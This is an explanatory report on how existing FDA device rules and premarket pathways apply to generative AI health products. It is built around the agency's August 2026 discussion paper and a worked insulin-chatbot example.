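# How existing FDA medical device pathways fit generative AI: the August 2026 consultation

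## What did the FDA ask in August 2026, and what rules does it start from?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices sold in the United States, from bandages and heart valves to software that reads scans. Its Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) oversees these devices and reviews the riskier ones before they reach the market. On 18 August 2026, CDRH published a discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI, meaning AI models that produce new content such as text, images or audio and may answer the same input differently each time. Device law developed around products with a stated purpose and behavior that a maker can test before sale. With generative AI, the purpose is harder to define and the behavior is harder to test, and the FDA wants advice on how to handle this.

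### When software counts as a medical device

Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body by other than chemical means. Software can meet this definition, though Congress has excluded some types, such as certain programs for hospital administration. Whether a product uses AI doesn't determine whether it is a device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) highlights the discussion paper's statement that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for AI companies, so it has a stake in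 how the agency answers the questions it has raised.

A product's intended use is its medical purpose. The company responsible for the labeling sets it, but the FDA does not have to accept the company's description. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), a staff briefing for outside advisers, lists the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it as possible evidence of intended use. Several products with different intended uses can therefore run on one general-purpose model. In the staff's example, the same model could underlie a tool that identifies tumor tissue on a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report.

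The law sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high), and regulates the higher classes more heavily. General controls, such as registering the product and reporting harms, apply to every class, and most class I devices need no FDA review before sale. For class II, the agency can add special controls written for one type of device. The staff briefing lists monitoring after sale as a possible special control for generative AI.

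A device's class also helps determine how it reaches the market. A company whose low- or moderate-risk device resembles one already legally on sale files a 510(k), arguing that its device is substantially equivalent to the older one, the "predicate". If the risk is low or moderate but no predicate exists, the company files a De Novo request, which creates a new type of device. High-risk devices go through premarket approval (PMA), which has the strictest evidence requirements. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorizes together with a device, lets the company make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission.

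### How generative models differ from the AI in most authorized devices

The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. AI in medical devices has typically done one bounded job, such as outlining a structure on a scan, sorting an image into a category or estimating a patient's risk. The 2024 staff briefing describes such models as generally reproducible, even when nobody can fully explain them. That makes testing fairly simple in principle. The maker collects a representative sample of cases with known answers, runs them through the software and counts the errors.

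A generative model can take in almost anything a user types or uploads. In another of the staff's examples, a diagnostic chatbot might receive laboratory values, vital signs and a free-text account of what happened to the patient. It could then return a list of possible diagnoses for a combination of inputs that never came up in development. Staff called it unreasonable to evaluate every possible input to such a system.

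The answers also vary. These models build an output from probabilities learned over enormous datasets, so slightly rewording a request can change the response, and some developers want that variety. In a talk summarized in the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024), Dale Webster of Google described text outputs as effectively infinite in scope. A computer can score an image classifier's discrete answers, but a paragraph of medical advice can be factually correct and still miss what the user wanted to know. Webster thought judging it still took people, which is slow and expensive.

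A model may also state something false in the same confident tone as everything else, which the field calls a hallucination or confabulation. In medicine this creates a legal problem as well as a clinical one. Suppose a product summarizes a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and the summary includes a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned. The software has then done something closer to diagnosing than to summarizing. FDA staff used this example in 2024 to explain why hallucinations make it hard to establish the limits of a device's intended use, which the agency needs to know before it can classify the device.

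Finally, many of these products rest on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often comes from an outside supplier, who did not build it as a medical device. The device maker may know little about the model's architecture or training data, and the datasets are so large that even the model's developers typically cannot know everything in them. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that a finished product can also change through its prompts, its guardrails or the way it retrieves information, even when the model stays the same.

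It is unusual for one product to combine open inputs, shifting outputs and an opaque supplier, but none of these traits is wholly new to device regulation. For example, makers have long built devices on software they did not write. The FDA's position is that a maker who does this gives up control of the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device.

### What the discussion paper covers

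The 30-page paper came from the Digital Health Center of Excellence, a group within CDRH. The agency accepted comments in docket FDA-2026-N-7874 until 19 October 2026. People and organizations submitted more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

In its press release, the FDA connected the paper to the Trump Administration's aim of using AI to get innovative medical products to market faster. CDRH's director, Michelle Tarver, described an approach that "safeguards patients and consumers" and might be a model for regulators in other countries. The questions reflect both aims. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts them into five groups: risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, information about foundation models, and agentic systems.

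The FDA is considering a grid with two axes for assessing risk. One axis measures how independently a function acts, in four steps: it gives information without directing anyone, it directs a person to act, it acts under a clinician's supervision, or it acts alone. The other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. In agency examples reproduced by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy sits low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department sits high, although the software only produces words in both cases. The grid is separate from the three device classes, and the FDA has not explained how the two would correspond.

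To evaluate devices before sale, CDRH is considering what it calls a competency-based approach, loosely modeled on how the medical profession examines and licenses doctors. The maker would first run the device through benchmarks, which are standardized tests conducted away from patients, and then confirm its performance in clinical or near-clinical conditions. Both steps would test the finished product as users will encounter it, so a good score for the foundation model alone would not count.

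The remaining groups of questions cover issues that testing before sale cannot settle. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at authorization in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, and how device makers should handle changes, including those made by a model supplier. It asks whether suppliers would file confidential information about their models in a device master file, which device makers could cite with the supplier's permission. It also asks whether agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps or operate other software, need additional checks.

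The FDA uses guidance documents to explain how it applies the law and what evidence it expects. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the agency's web page for the paper. The paper proposes no change in policy, and its publication did not change the rules for submissions. It does not convey what evidence CDRH will expect in future submissions, and it leaves open whether its ideas fit within the FDA's existing legal powers or would need new ones.

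The paper is not draft guidance, although one trade roundup called it that on the day of publication, according to Innolitics. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's status correctly and still expects the comments to shape what the agency later asks for. That expectation seems fair, because a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the paper is meant to inform future guidance.

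### Who said that new frameworks may be needed

Some coverage of the consultation makes the stronger claim that generative AI needs a new kind of oversight. One source for this claim is *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from Medmarc, which insures life science and medical device companies. Medmarc reports that the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC), a panel of outside experts, suggested in November 2024 that the agency may need new strategies and regulatory frameworks for several types of risk, including ethical and usability risks.

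The committee's records largely support this. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), members "posited that new strategies, controls, governance, and frameworks may be needed" to address risks specific to generative AI, including ethics and usability. The FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) repeat this sentence because they reproduce the summary, so they don't independently confirm it.

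However, the word "regulatory" is Medmarc's, and it changes the meaning. Committee members were answering a question about risk controls, and the FDA's examples of these were governance, training and feedback mechanisms. In the same answer, members called for frameworks covering the infrastructure that particular care settings need before they deploy these tools. A hospital's procedure for checking AI output would fit that description. In the summary, the committee doesn't call for replacing the 510(k), De Novo or PMA routes, and some of its comments suggest building on the current system. It took the FDA's existing surveillance and change management as a baseline, called PCCPs a useful framework, and wanted the amount of evidence to depend on risk, as it already does.

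At its first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, DHAC made mostly practical recommendations. Members wanted submissions to describe the intended use and care setting in detail, the expertise a user needs, whether a human reviews the output, and what the maker knows about the foundation model, including its guardrails and likely failures. They also asked for hallucination rates, estimates of uncertainty, the severity of errors and the results of stress tests, alongside familiar measures such as sensitivity and specificity. They wanted every submission to include a plan for monitoring the device after sale. They acknowledged that a maker using someone else's model might struggle to supply all the other information, and said the monitoring plan would matter more in that case. They came closest to asking for new regulatory mechanisms when they saw a need for new tools and frameworks to evaluate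 foundation models and their effect on a device.

Members also considered a trained human in the loop essential to safety. On the second day, Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a radiology practice group, presented data from a panel of radiologists who had reviewed 3,000 AI-drafted reports. They found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafted impressions, compared with 1% after radiologists had edited the drafts. (The minutes also list 0.5% for an approach with expert review built in, and the difference is not explained.) The errors included wrong counts, the wrong side of the body and missed findings. Review removed most of the errors but not all, though the data cover one system in one specialty, and Kottler works for a company that uses such tools.

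Several invited speakers and members of the public went much further than the committee. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that the FDA should presume some generative devices to be class III or create new, more rigorous pathways for them. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego suggested that the agency consider whether the 510(k) is adequate for AI algorithms. Noah Zimmerman, speaking in the public hearing, thought the FDA could use existing frameworks to assess these devices by their intended use and risk. The committee adopted none of these individual opinions.

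In their briefing, prepared before the meeting, FDA staff wrote that the agency "will need new evaluation strategies" to understand generative AI in medical devices. That is firmer than anything in the committee's summary, but it concerns only evidence and testing. Just before that passage, the staff noted that new intended uses would go through existing routes such as De Novo or PMA. Troy Tazbaz, then head of the Digital Health Center of Excellence, left the broader question open on the second morning. "Do we need different evaluation frameworks? Do we need different guidance?" he asked the members, according to the transcript, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Day 2 Conference* (2024).

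In August 2026, CDRH accepted that the established ways of evaluating software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit devices that use generative AI, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency has not said that the pathways themselves fail, and a new method of testing could in principle supply the evidence for a 510(k), a De Novo request or a PMA.

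The discussion paper cites two recent studies that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for effective evaluation under current device frameworks and proposed regulation modeled on medical training and licensing. CDRH draws on that proposal, describing its own idea as inspired "at a high level" by the assessment of clinicians and adapted to device law, but it does not endorse the studies' finding about current frameworks.

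Medmarc is less reliable on this part. It writes that CDRH may have little choice but to require robust evidence after sale, but the agency wrote only that CDRH "is considering whether it is appropriate" to rely more on monitoring, as quoted by Innolitics. Medmarc also mistakes the competency idea for a way of credentialing health care professionals, when the idea is to examine the device.

### How long the last round took

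Many companies had expected draft guidance in 2026, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and the law firm warns that formal policy could now be months or years away. It compares this with the FDA's earlier work on AI devices in general. The agency issued a discussion paper in 2019, mainly about software that changes after authorization, and an action plan in 2021. The key guidance documents came years after that.

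Companies could see what the FDA would accept before the guidance came out, because the agency was already making policy case by case. It authorized the first PCCPs in 2020, several years before Congress wrote that power into law and before guidance set out the process. One earlier round is weak evidence for what the FDA will do this time, and the political pressure to move quickly is greater now. But if the FDA follows the same course, makers of generative devices will first learn what it expects from its decisions on individual products.

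## Which generative AI health products need FDA authorization at all?

A company needs a 510(k), De Novo or PMA only if its product is a device. Many health products built on generative AI are not devices, or belong to groups that the FDA has chosen not to regulate. Congress set much of the boundary in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section excludes five kinds of software function from the definition of a device. Congress wrote it about six years before ChatGPT appeared, with much more predictable software in mind.

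### What Congress took out of the device definition

The exclusions cover software for running a health care facility (such as billing and scheduling), encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping electronic patient records, storing or displaying test results, and supporting clinicians' decisions. They apply to individual functions, not whole products, so a hospital assistant that books appointments and also suggests diagnoses may have one function that is excluded and another that is not.

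Congress also let the FDA regulate an excluded function as a device if the agency finds, after notice and public comment, that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The exclusions do not apply to software that meets the criteria for class III.

Documentation tools resemble the software covered by the records exclusion, which transfers, stores, converts or displays the equivalent of a paper chart. Under FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019), an app that records a conversation between clinician and patient and sends it to the patient is not a device. An AI scribe does more, because it composes a note. In December 2024 MedTech Dive reported that such tools were already writing clinical notes for physicians without FDA regulation. The exclusion does not apply if the maker intends the software to interpret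 or analyze records in order to diagnose or treat. An occasional invented diagnosis probably doesn't change what the maker intended, but a scribe that routinely adds its own assessment of the patient is hard to describe as record-keeping software.

### Can a language model meet the conditions for decision support?

The exclusion for clinical decision support matters most for generative AI. To qualify, a function must meet all four of its conditions. The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not binding on companies or the agency.

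**No images or signals.** The maker must not intend the software to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. A model that takes only typed symptoms meets this criterion. Many models also accept pictures, and the FDA treats any picture as a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose, whatever the reason someone took it. A clinician can also paste a pattern into a chat box as text. One glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous monitor are a pattern. In one of the agency's examples, five consecutive heartbeat intervals from a patient's record count as a pattern.

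**Medical information from accepted sources.** The software must work with material such as symptoms, test results, practice guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. The FDA expects any information that isn't about the patient to be independently verified as accurate, reliable and not missing anything material. It is unclear how this applies to a language model, because the FDA describes the condition as one about inputs and does not settle whether training data counts as an input. A tool that looks up current guidelines and answers from them has a stronger case for meeting this condition than a model that relies on its training alone.

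**Recommendations to a professional.** The user must be a health care professional, and the software must support that person's judgment without replacing or directing it. Software that gives a list of options, ranked or not, meets this criterion, but software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive does not. A developer can instruct a model to answer with a list, but if a doctor then asks for the best option, the model will usually name one.

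The FDA softened this part in January 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single, specific answer instead of a list was a device. The agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that it will not enforce device requirements, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change substantive but "a bit confusing", because the new text still treats a specific output as failing the condition. The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of nearly identical products:

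| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA would still oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose a bacterial infection |
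| Drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, with a diagnosis based on guidelines | Also analyzes the image |
| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |

The maker of a narrow tool can check in advance whether only one option is appropriate, but nobody can check this for every question that a general clinical model might answer. Such a model may give a single answer that is right for one patient, then give the next patient a single answer that leaves out reasonable alternatives.

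The software must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA suggests that makers identify the inputs, explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, describe the data behind it, and show what is known and unknown about the particular patient. It wants this information even when the software is complex or proprietary. Using AI does not disqualify a product, since the agency names AI techniques among the methods a maker might describe.

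The agency's examples, such as a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, show how much it expects. The tool was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It is a device because the clinician cannot see which inputs it considered, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables drove the recommendation. The same information would be hard to provide for most general-purpose models, and a company that licenses its model may not have it. A language model can write a rationale for its advice, but the rationale may not reflect how the model produced that advice. Links to the guideline passages behind a recommendation are more useful, because a doctor can read the passages and disagree. The FDA has not said publicly whether such links would be enough for a generative product, though it does accept alternative approaches that make independent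 review possible.

A product used under time pressure fails this condition, because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. Its revised guidance moved both concerns to this condition from the one about recommendations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes the agency's evidence on automation bias, for which the guidance cites only one conference paper, from 2004.

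A text-only tool that helps clinicians with non-urgent decisions and shows the guidelines it used could plausibly meet all four conditions. An open-ended assistant is much harder to keep within them. The conditions depend on what the maker intends, so one answer outside them may not matter. But a maker that lets users ask any kind of question will find it hard to argue that it intended only the permitted ones.

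The FDA issued the revision on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, as the National Law Review noted, and reissued it on 29 January to delete leftover wording about time-critical decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found useful clarifications but no fundamental shift toward deregulation. The new leniency is also less secure than a statutory exclusion, because a product under enforcement discretion may still be a device in law and the FDA can change its policy without going to Congress.

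### Wellness advice and the Dexcom example

Consumer products cannot use the decision-support exclusion, because their users are not health care professionals. Many companies rely on the wellness provisions instead. Section 520(o) excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets out a slightly broader policy, which covers low-risk products with purely wellness uses and allows some claims that mention disease, such as that healthy habits "may help living well with" type 2 diabetes.

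A company could therefore sell a chatbot for managing stress without FDA review, but the same chatbot would be a device if the company claimed it treated an anxiety disorder.

The FDA also revised this policy on 6 January. Noninvasive products that estimate values such as blood pressure or blood glucose may now count as wellness products, but only if the maker intends the values solely for wellness, does not offer the product as a substitute for an authorized device, and does not use the values to guide medical care. Values that resemble clinical measurements need validation. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reads the revision as a broader view of what is low risk.

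Such a product may also tell users that seeing a professional could help, as long as the message doesn't name a disease, describe the reading as abnormal or recommend treatment. A maker can check a fixed message in advance, but a generative model writes a new one each time, and a single reply that mentions hypertension would break those limits. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns of ambiguities that may be hard to handle in practice. The policy permits some claims about living with a disease, yet it lists references to specific diseases among the features that disqualify a product. The FDA may have meant that list only for products with sensors, but the text doesn't make this clear.

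In December 2024, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom tested the wellness boundary by adding generative AI to the weekly reports from Stelo, its over-the-counter sensor. The FDA had cleared Stelo that March for adults who don't take insulin, including people with type 2 diabetes. The AI feature uses Google's Gemini models to look for patterns in a user's data and offer tips on diet, exercise and sleep. Dexcom advertised "actionable insights to help improve metabolic health". A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company had evaluated the feature against FDA guidance, and that the feature required no premarket submission and gave no medical advice.

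That is the company's own reading, though Dexcom said it was consulting the FDA as it went. The reading is plausible, since tips about meals and sleep are ordinary wellness content. But the sensor is a regulated device, some of its users have diabetes, and the advice responds to their glucose levels. If the feature told a user to change a medicine, the wellness argument would fail. The FDA's example of a treatment tool, which uses similar data, is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from meals, blood glucose and planned activity. That software is a device. It addresses a patient and supports a time-critical decision, so it fails two of the decision-support conditions, and it would still fail them if a language model replaced its formula.

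### Chatbots that people ask for medical advice

General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case because people use them as medical products, though their makers do not sell them that way. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare. Both let consumers connect their medical records and wellness data to a chatbot, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. OpenAI says its product supports medical care and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

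Quincy Martin and Alex Peile reject that disclaimer in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard. They point out that the FDA can also consider what a maker knows about how customers use its product. OpenAI knows that people ask health questions. They argue that if OpenAI builds a product that reads people's records and does not stop them from seeking a diagnosis, diagnosis is part of the intended use.

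Part of this argument is strong. The FDA need not accept OpenAI's disclaimer, and the agency's decision-support guidance states that software functions making recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". The argument is weaker where it infers intent from missing guardrails. A maker can foresee a use, and even fail to prevent it, without having designed the product for it, and the FDA has not publicly adopted this broader view of intent. Martin and Peile also think the FDA should be obligated to act, but Section 520(o) expressly preserves the agency's discretion not to enforce the rules, so proving that a chatbot is a device would not by itself force the FDA to do anything.

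In January, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, signaled regulatory restraint. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* quotes him as saying of tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion". Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* reports that he said companies could provide information without FDA regulation unless they claimed that something was medical grade. These television remarks were looser than the guidance the FDA had just issued, and a chatbot that recommends a treatment to a patient does more than provide information.

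Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* reported that most AI mental health tools on the market were not FDA-regulated. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI in digital mental health devices, which the FDA defined as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. But the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

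Although the committee had set general chatbots aside, William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, MedTech Dive reported. He also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health. A product marketed as an AI therapist for depression is clearly a device, but a general chatbot may give similar advice to someone who confides in it about depression.

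### Where business groups and patient advocates want the line

The August 2026 discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions the FDA regulates as devices, which Covington identifies as a threshold issue for developers. The FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative functions now used in health care "may not be functions that are the focus of FDA's device regulatory oversight", but does not say which. It also says that some agentic systems may be devices and others may not, again without specifying which. Developers cannot use the paper's risk grid to find out, because it rates how risky a function is, not whether it is a device.

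In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to decide whether each function is a device, including under section 520(o), before applying the grid. It also asks the agency to clarify that using generative AI, operating in a clinical setting, or having safeguards does not by itself determine whether a function is a device. The Chamber's members include device makers and model suppliers, who would benefit from a narrow reading of what counts as a device. Its proposed order is still sound, because the FDA has no reason to rate the device risk of software it cannot regulate as a device.

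Others worry more about what such an exercise would leave out. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health.

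Settling device status first might not favor the Chamber's members, because some consumer chatbots could come under the FDA's authority if the agency applied its own statement about recommendations to patients. Abinader's request is harder to meet through device law, which depends on intended use. If a companion app is neither marketed nor designed for a medical purpose, the FDA would probably need new powers from Congress, or another regulator would have to act.

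The uncertainty is affecting what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that most generative AI tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies are concentrating on administrative work and on following up established guidelines until the agency explains what it will require.

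## How would a generative AI product go through the existing premarket pathways?

Suppose a company builds a chatbot for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting (basal) insulin, which controls blood glucose between meals and overnight. Users connect a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor worn on the skin, and the chatbot asks about recent low blood sugar, missed doses and illness. It then tells them how many units of insulin to add to or subtract from their dose. The company licenses the foundation model from an outside supplier, and no clinician approves the individual dose changes. Legally, the chatbot is fairly clearly a device, because it recommends treatment to patients and so cannot use the exclusion for decision support.

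The law would initially put this chatbot in class III, whatever its risk, because it was not on the market before 28 May 1976, when Congress created the current system. The FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that a 510(k) review determines both a device's class and whether the company may sell it. If the FDA finds the chatbot substantially equivalent to a class II predicate, the chatbot goes into class II and must meet the same requirements as the predicate. Otherwise it stays in class III, and the company needs either a De Novo classification or a PMA.

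### Could an insulin calculator serve as the predicate?

According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a 510(k) must show that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and is at least as safe and effective, and that any differences in technology do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Reviewers follow a set order, considering intended use and technology before performance data, as shown in the *510(k) Decision Making Flowchart*, a copy of the FDA's chart from the nonprofit Digital Medicine Society (DiMe).

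The company would find a predicate more easily than most makers of generative devices. In 2018 the FDA created a class II device type, the insulin therapy adjustment device. FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) defines it as a device that uses biological inputs, including data from a continuous glucose monitor, to recommend changes in insulin therapy for people with diabetes. FDA's online database *Product Classification* lists, under the same regulation, software that suggests insulin doses from glucose monitor values "and/or other relevant information". A companion database, FDA's *TPLC*, lists Dexcom, Insulet and Welldoc as makers of such software.

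Some products under the regulation would make poor predicates. For example, another FDA entry covers calculators that help health care professionals adjust insulin pump settings. If the company chose one of those calculators as its predicate, it would have to explain why it had removed the professional, who can reject a bad recommendation before it reaches the patient.

A chatbot that diagnoses whatever a patient describes would probably have no predicate. The examples of new intended uses in FDA's staff briefing, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), include diagnosis across broad areas of medicine and care delivered directly to patients with little or no professional oversight. The second example could also apply to the insulin chatbot if the company presented it as a replacement for visits to a diabetes clinic.

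### Keeping the chatbot to one intended use

On paper, the chatbot and an insulin calculator have the same intended use, but the company also has to keep the chatbot from going beyond that use. FDA staff gave the example of an app that looks up whether an herb and a drug interact. The agency generally doesn't enforce device rules against a conventional version because the risk is low. A generative version might also recommend a different combination, which would be a function the maker never planned.

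The insulin chatbot could stray from its intended use in the same way. A user might mention an upset stomach and ask whether to stop taking metformin, a common diabetes tablet. Unlike a calculator, the chatbot could answer, and its answer would be treatment advice outside the intended use. The company would therefore have to claim a narrow use and show that the chatbot declines other requests. If it claimed to offer general help with diabetes, the chatbot's intended use would no longer match that of an insulin calculator.

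That choice is commercially awkward. People like chatbots partly because they can ask them anything, so one that refuses most questions loses much of its advantage over a calculator with a few boxes to fill in.

### Does generative AI raise different questions?

The chatbot's technology differs from a calculator's, but that does not rule out a 510(k). The reviewer has to decide whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they do, the FDA will find the chatbot not substantially equivalent, regardless of its test results.

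FDA staff considered almost exactly this situation in their 2024 briefing. They imagined a generative device and a non-generative predicate with the same intended use. Because of the uncertainty that generative AI introduces, they thought the agency would likely find differences in technology that "raise different questions of safety and effectiveness". They added that the effect on classification is most evident in the 510(k) program, the agency's largest premarket program. The briefing is the clearest public indication of how the FDA might treat the insulin chatbot, but it is not policy, and its wording ("it is likely" that the device "could be found" to differ) leaves room for exceptions.

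For a calculator, a reviewer needs to know whether the formula is sound, whether the glucose data are accurate and whether users understand the result. For the chatbot, the reviewer also needs to know whether two patients with the same readings would get the same dose if they described their week differently, whether a frustrated user could get the model to recommend a larger increase by arguing with it, and whether it might report a reading that the sensor never recorded.

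The company could reply that the FDA has always needed to know whether insulin software recommends safe doses, and that variable outputs only mean more testing. The product can still use the 510(k) pathway if it needs more data to answer an old question, but not if it raises a different one. The company's argument is reasonable for small differences in wording. It is weaker if the phrasing of a user's message can change the dose, since a calculator that takes only numbers cannot fail in that way.

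The company could avoid much of this dispute by using a fixed formula to calculate the dose and the language model only to collect information and explain the result. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through a 510(k) in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. With that design, a reviewer would mainly need to know whether the model passes the right readings to the formula and reports the answer unchanged. But the company would give up some features it might have wanted from generative AI, such as a dose that accounts for a user's description of an illness.

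If the chatbot got past this step, the FDA would look at performance data. Reviewers first decide whether the company's test methods are acceptable, then whether the results show substantial equivalence. Open-ended outputs raise separate testing questions, but FDA staff did not think every generative device would need new methods. They suggested that controls on inputs and outputs, careful prompting, or a foundation model built for one topic could make existing quantitative tests usable.

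The staff also listed design details that a submission might include, such as built-in prompts, any further training for the device's specific task, and the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words. A low temperature would make the chatbot more consistent, though a rephrased message could still get a different answer.

### Writing new controls through De Novo

If the 510(k) failed, the company could ask for a De Novo classification. It could also skip the 510(k) if it decided that no suitable predicate existed, an option Congress added in 2012. The FDA has 120 days by law to decide a De Novo request, but the request for DreaMed Advisor Pro, which created the insulin adjustment device type, took almost ten months.

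To put the chatbot in class II, the FDA would have to conclude that general controls are not enough to assure safety and effectiveness, and that it knows enough to write special controls that would assure them. In the DreaMed case, it identified five risks and matched each with measures to reduce it. The first was that wrong or extreme dose changes could make blood glucose too low or too high. The others were misread results, misunderstandings about how to use the device, insecure data transmission and corrupted data.

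The resulting controls would bind the chatbot if it joined this type through a 510(k), and they would be an obvious model for a new De Novo type. Several of them suit a calculator much better than a language model:

| Existing special control | Difficulty for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Describe the required inputs, including how many data points and over what period | Users can type anything, including events they half remember |
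| Describe the types of recommendation and how the device generates them | The company can describe the system but may be unable to trace a particular dose to a rule |
| Show that users understand the recommendations | The wording changes from one conversation to the next |
| Minimize dosing errors and reduce the remaining risk to a clinically acceptable level | An error may appear in one conversation and not in the next, even with the same data |
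| Name the compatible insulins and describe the device's limitations in the labeling | A user may ask about another insulin, and the model may answer |

Good design could address some of these problems. The company could make the product withhold a dose until it has a set number of overnight readings, give every recommendation in the same approved sentence, and limit dose changes in a way the language model cannot override. It would still be difficult to explain how the model arrives at a recommendation. The FDA might accept a description of the system together with strong clinical evidence, or it might write a different control for generative products.

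In 2024, FDA staff suggested that special controls for a generative device might require monitoring after sale and notification if the device is not performing as intended. Both seem relevant to an insulin chatbot, because a rare and dangerous answer may not appear until thousands of people have used it. But class II still requires enough information to write effective controls before the product goes on sale, and a promise to collect data later doesn't by itself meet that requirement.

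If the De Novo request succeeded, the chatbot would become a predicate for its type, and a competitor with a similar product could file a 510(k) comparing its device with the chatbot. Their shared use of generative AI would no longer raise a different question, although a particular model or design still might. The new type would cover only products with the same intended use, so a chatbot that adjusted asthma medicine would need its own predicate or De Novo request.

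### When would the company need a PMA?

The legal definition of class III requires more than high risk. The device must support human life, be of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or present a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. There must also be too little information to show that general and special controls would provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The insulin chatbot could easily meet the first condition, since a large overdose can kill, so its class would depend mainly on whether there is enough information to show that those controls would be adequate.

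The FDA had enough information to write controls for conventional insulin software, but it might not have enough for a chatbot whose maker could not keep its outputs within limits or find out much about the underlying model. Writing controls would be especially difficult for a model that kept learning from its users. FDA staff wrote in 2024 that the agency had not yet authorized any AI device with an "unlocked" model, one that changes with use.

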